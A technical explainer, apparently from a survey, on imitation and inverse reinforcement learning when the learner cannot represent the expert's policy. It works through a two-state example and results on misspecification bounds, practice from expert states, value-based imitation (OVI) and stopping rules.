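Suppose that the expert always goes Left in X and Right in Y, earning 2 per step, and that the learner cannot tell X from Y. Like the expert with the same limitation, this learner does best by always going Right, which earns 1.5 per step. This expert goes Right half the time, so a learner that copies its action frequencies earns only 1 per step. Neither more demonstrations nor more computing time can remove the gap of 0.5 per step between the learner's best policy and the expert's.

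The learner may not find the better policy by playing the game. If the adversary can use any reward between 0 and 1, it can give 1 to Left in X and to Right in Y, and 0 to everything else. A learner that goes Right with probability p then loses 1 in X with probability p and 1 in Y with probability 1 − p, so its gap averages 0.5 whatever p is. With narrower reward classes, the worst-case gap does depend on the policy. The table gives the worst-case gap per step.

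| Rewards the adversary may use | Always Left | Each action half the time | Always Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up to 1 for Left in X, up to 3 for Right in Y | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Up to 3 for Left in X, up to 1 for Right in Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| At most 1 in total for Left in X and Right in Y | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the last three rows, all other actions give zero reward. In the second row, the learner always goes Right. In the third, which excludes the true reward, it always goes Left and gets only 0.5 per step. In the last row, the learner does not know which mistake loses more reward, so it guards against both by copying the expert's frequencies.

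The learner cannot work out which row to use from the optimal expert's behaviour, because that behaviour does not show which preference is stronger. An expert who also could not tell X from Y would have revealed the stronger preference by always going Right. A noisy expert can reveal it too. Suppose the observer records the states during training, although the learner will not see them later, and the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This expert goes Right 61% of the time, so a learner that copies its frequencies earns 1.11 per step. But the observer can infer from the expert's choices that a mistake reduces the reward by 1 in X and by 3 in Y. Since the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy, it does better to plan with these figures, always going Right and earning 1.5 per step.

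### Why expert realisability often fails

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues distinguish misspecification error, which arises because Π lacks the expert's policy, from the errors due to limited demonstrations and imperfect optimisation. One cause of misspecification is that the learner and the expert perceive different things. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that human drivers understand at a junction. Engineers also often train walking robots to imitate a simulated expert that has information no real robot would have.

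The learner may also be physically unable to do everything the expert can. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement because its body is different. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly through manufacturing and wear, so demonstrations recorded on one may not suit the other exactly.

### Finding the best available policy

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies how to find the best policy in a given class without assuming that the class contains an optimal one. In imitation learning, the learner faces this problem without seeing the reward.

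Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ask what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing time. They assume that it knows the transition probabilities and chooses from a finite set of policies. Their method is a tournament. For each pair of policies, it finds the function of states and actions that best tells the two apart. It then selects the policy whose averages on all these functions are closest to the expert's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

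3/(1 − γ) × min over π in Π of ‖d^π − d^E‖₁ + a term of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/N)/(1 − γ).

Here d^π and d^E are the occupancy measures of π and the expert, rescaled to sum to 1, and N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

The first term can be uninformative. In the two-state example, every policy that ignores the state is at distance 1 from the expert, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 30, although no policy can lose more than 10. The tournament also selects a poor policy here. The learner's policies differ only in how often they go Right, so the functions measure only that. If the set contains "always Left", "always Right" and an even mixture, the tournament selects the mixture, which matches the expert's frequencies and earns 1 per step instead of 1.5.

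The tournament is also impractical for large sets, since 1,000 policies form almost 500,000 pairs. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a lower bound from Zeyu Jia and colleagues to show that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid a very large search. For any number of steps H and any C up to 2ᴴ (about a billion for 30 steps), there are problems with two actions and a set of C policies that does not contain the expert's. To get within 1/4 of the best return on these problems, a learner needs on the order of either C questions to the expert or C trials in a simulator that it can set to any state.

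This bound applies even if the learner knows the reward and the expert answers each question with the exact value of an action. Such advice can therefore be nearly useless when the expert's policy is outside the class, because the expert's values describe what happens if the expert takes over after the action, but the learner has to continue by itself. A learner with only recorded demonstrations has even less information.

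### Practising from the expert's states

Finding a good policy for a given reward can require exploring an enormous number of paths. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, it can avoid most of this exploration by starting its practice runs in states from the demonstrations, because it then only has to search near the expert's path.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two ways this can fail when the learner cannot match the expert. The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states, like a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get that far by itself. Or it may reach them but be unable to continue as the expert would, like a robot arm that can bring a peg to a hole but lacks the sense of touch needed to insert it.

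Suppose a narrow bridge leads to a reward of 10 and a road leads to a reward of 6. The expert always crosses the bridge, but the learner falls off 90% of the time. The learner practises from the expert's states, so it learns to collect the 10 on the far side but never practises on the road. If its untrained behaviour on the road earns nothing, the bridge looks better at the start because it earns 1 on average, so the learner takes the bridge and misses the reward of 6.

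To identify when practice from the expert's states is enough, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the policy completeness error. Let Adv(s, a) be the gain from taking action a in state s before returning to the learner's current policy, under some reward. The error for that policy and reward is

E[maxₐ Adv(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E[Σₐ π′(a|s) Adv(s, a)],

where s is a random state from the expert's visits. The first term is the largest possible improvement with a free choice of action in every state, and the second is the largest improvement that a policy in Π can make. The reward-agnostic error, ε_Π, is the largest value of this difference over all policies in Π and all rewards in ℛ.

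With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's return then falls short of the expert's by at most

H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(log|ℛ|/n),

up to constants, where ε is the accuracy of the search for a better policy and n is the number of times the algorithm updates the reward. More computing time reduces the last two terms but not the first. In the two-state example with rewards between 0 and 1, a free choice in each state can earn 1 per step when a learner that ignores the state can earn only 0.5. So ε_Π is 0.5, and the first term equals this learner's worst-case gap exactly.

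If ε_Π stays constant as H grows, the loss grows only in proportion to H. Copying the expert's actions without practice can be much worse. Suppose a copying learner has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps and can never recover from one. It loses about 37 steps of reward on average, compared with one step if it could always recover immediately. But ε_Π can be as large as H, and the bound then grows as H². Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether a mistake is one that no policy could recover from, such as falling off a cliff.

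### Choosing better starting points

If the expert's states are poor starting points, the learner could practise from states that its own best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest approximating its states with other recordings, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body. How much the recordings help depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner's best policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the recordings. If the policy spends 20% of its time in a state that makes up 5% of the recordings, the coefficient is at least 4.

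However, the extra recordings can lower the bound only when expert demonstrations are scarce. They reduce the statistical error but multiply the misspecification error by the coefficient, which is at least 1.

The experiments support the intuition more strongly. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The expert took the upper corridor and earned a reward of 1. A wall blocked that corridor for the learner, which could earn at most 0.9 by taking the lower one. The experiment compared three versions of the imitation game that differed only in where practice began: at the normal start, in the expert's states, or in states from a policy trained in the learner's own maze. The learner solved the maze only with the third version.

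In this experiment, the researchers also narrowed the reward class by hand. The classifier that supplied the reward received only how far the robot had moved along the maze, not which corridor it was in. With that information, the classifier could have penalised the learner for using the only open route. The extra recordings also made the task easier, since they came from a policy that had already solved the learner's maze.

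In a milder test, each episode ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half of the maze. Practising from states in the first half again sped up learning, but by less. The researchers also changed the bodies of simulated robots. One humanoid had a right thigh 50% thicker than the expert's and different joint ranges, so it could not start in the expert's poses. It learned faster when it started from poses that suited its own body than when it always started from the beginning.

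### More data can lead to the wrong compromise

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how quickly the imitation game improves with more data. They add the bonus for randomness from the MCE model and assume that rewards are weighted sums of d features. The learner can therefore represent only the MCE policies for those rewards. They measure error by the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's. With n trajectories, and once n is large enough, the error is at most

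(error of the best policy in the class) + (a term of order 1/n).

If the class contains the expert's policy, the first term is zero. If transitions are also deterministic, the second term is of order d/n, so quadrupling the data cuts the bound to a quarter. Earlier guarantees for this kind of game shrank as 1/√n, so the same increase in data only halved the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this deterministic case.

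When the class does not contain the expert's policy, the learner converges just as quickly to the policy closest to it in KL divergence, which may not have the highest return. Suppose the learner's only feature is 1 for Right and 0 for Left in every state. For the optimal expert in the two-state world, the closest policy in the class chooses each action half the time. Its divergence from the expert is log 2, or about 0.69, per step. The divergence of "always Right" is infinite, because it never goes Left, as the expert does in X. More data therefore brings the learner closer to an average reward of 1 per step, although a large enough weight on Right would give it almost 1.5.

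If the true reward is in the class, the learner's return approaches the expert's even if their trajectories still differ. The even mixture earns as much as the expert under every reward that depends only on how often the agent goes Right. It earns less here because the true reward also depends on the state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare IRL with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the expert's actions. If computing time doesn't matter, they recommend IRL when a few features can describe the expert's reward but the policy is hard to describe directly. They recommend cloning when a simple formula gives the expert's policy but no reward in the class of rewards being considered produces it.

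### Representing values instead of policies

A learner can sometimes match the expert's return without reproducing the expert's exact policy. Suppose an expert breaks ties between equally good routes according to the weather. A learner that reproduces the policy has to represent how the weather affects the expert's choice, but one that represents only the value of each route can ignore the weather.

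Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use this idea in an algorithm called OVI. It relies on an identity for the expert's lead over the learner:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σₕ E[Σₐ (π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^E(s, a)].

Here s is the state that the *learner* reaches at step h, and Q^E is the expert's action value, including the reward the expert would collect afterwards. The learner does not know Q^E, so an adversary picks, from a class of candidate functions, the one that most favours the expert's choices. The learner visits states by following its own policy and asks what the expert would do there. If the class contains Q^E, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with powers of H and 1/ε, but does not depend on how complicated the expert's policy is.

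Viano and colleagues also prove that the learner needs to be able to make queries. The table shows whether a learner that does not know the transition probabilities can, in general, imitate efficiently in problems with more than one step.

| The learner's class contains | From recordings only | With questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
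| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The first row does not contradict Abbeel and Ng, because their learner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that doesn't know them can tell from a reward which states are good, but not how to reach those states.

A problem with three states shows why recordings are not enough in the second row. Two first actions have the same value because the expert would act well after either, but the expert always takes the same one. A learner that derives its policy from values alone treats them equally, so half the time it reaches a state that never appears in the recordings. There it has to guess between two actions, so it loses at least 1/4 of a unit of reward on average, however many recordings it has. It could learn the right action by asking the expert once in that state.

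OVI does not require an optimal expert if the class contains the expert's true value function. Viano and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, under which the class only has to contain a function that gives the highest value to every action the expert ever takes. They prove that learners that derive their policies from values can need an optimal expert under this condition. For example, the two-state expert who chooses the better action 90% of the time sometimes takes each action in each state, so the function gives all actions in a state the same value. A learner that relies on this function chooses at random and earns 1 per step, while the expert earns 1.8.

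In four standard control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with neural networks no larger than the expert's. The expert's network had 64 units in each of two layers, and the learners' had between 2 and 64. Behavioural cloning and DAgger, an older method that also queries the expert, performed well with 64 units but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2. This fits the theory, but shrinking the network only indirectly tests whether a learner can represent a value more easily than a policy.

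The method does not help a learner that lacks information about the state. In the two-state world, Left is better in X and Right is better in Y, so a learner that cannot tell X from Y cannot represent the expert's values either.

### Stopping when imitation becomes unreliable

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) let the learner stop, or hand control back to the expert, when it may no longer be acting as the expert would. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment, but only the expert's states from a test environment with different transition probabilities. It has to stop rarely in the training environment and lose little reward before stopping in the test environment.

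The algorithm picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a few others that also fit. The learner continues while they all agree and stops at the first disagreement, because the demonstrations then no longer determine what the expert would do. In one experiment, a simulated pendulum was 40% heavier in the test environment than in training. Handing over to the expert recovered 99.8% of the return that a learner that never stopped would have lost, and the learner handed over in 2.4% of training episodes. For a two-legged robot with its motor strength cut to 40%, the figures were 51% and 1.6%. These experiments tested changes in the environment and did not test experts whose policies are outside the learner's policy class.

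For experts outside the class, Goel and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Let Δ be the smallest probability, over the policies in the class, of differing from the expert at least once during a trajectory, taking the worse of the two environments. When both the expert and the learner's policies are deterministic, the rate of stopping in training and the loss before stopping in the test environment (as a share of the largest possible total cost) are both at most of order

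√Δ + √(L/m) + √(L/n),

where m and n are the numbers of trajectories from the two environments and L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. They leave open how to compute this version of the stopping rule efficiently.

The guarantee is useful only if differences from the expert are rare over a whole trajectory. If Δ is 1%, √Δ is 10%. But if the best policy has a 1% chance of differing from the expert at each of 100 steps, Δ is 63% and √Δ is about 80%. A deterministic learner that cannot tell X from Y differs from the optimal expert on about half of all steps, so Δ is close to 1 after a few steps and the bound guarantees nothing.
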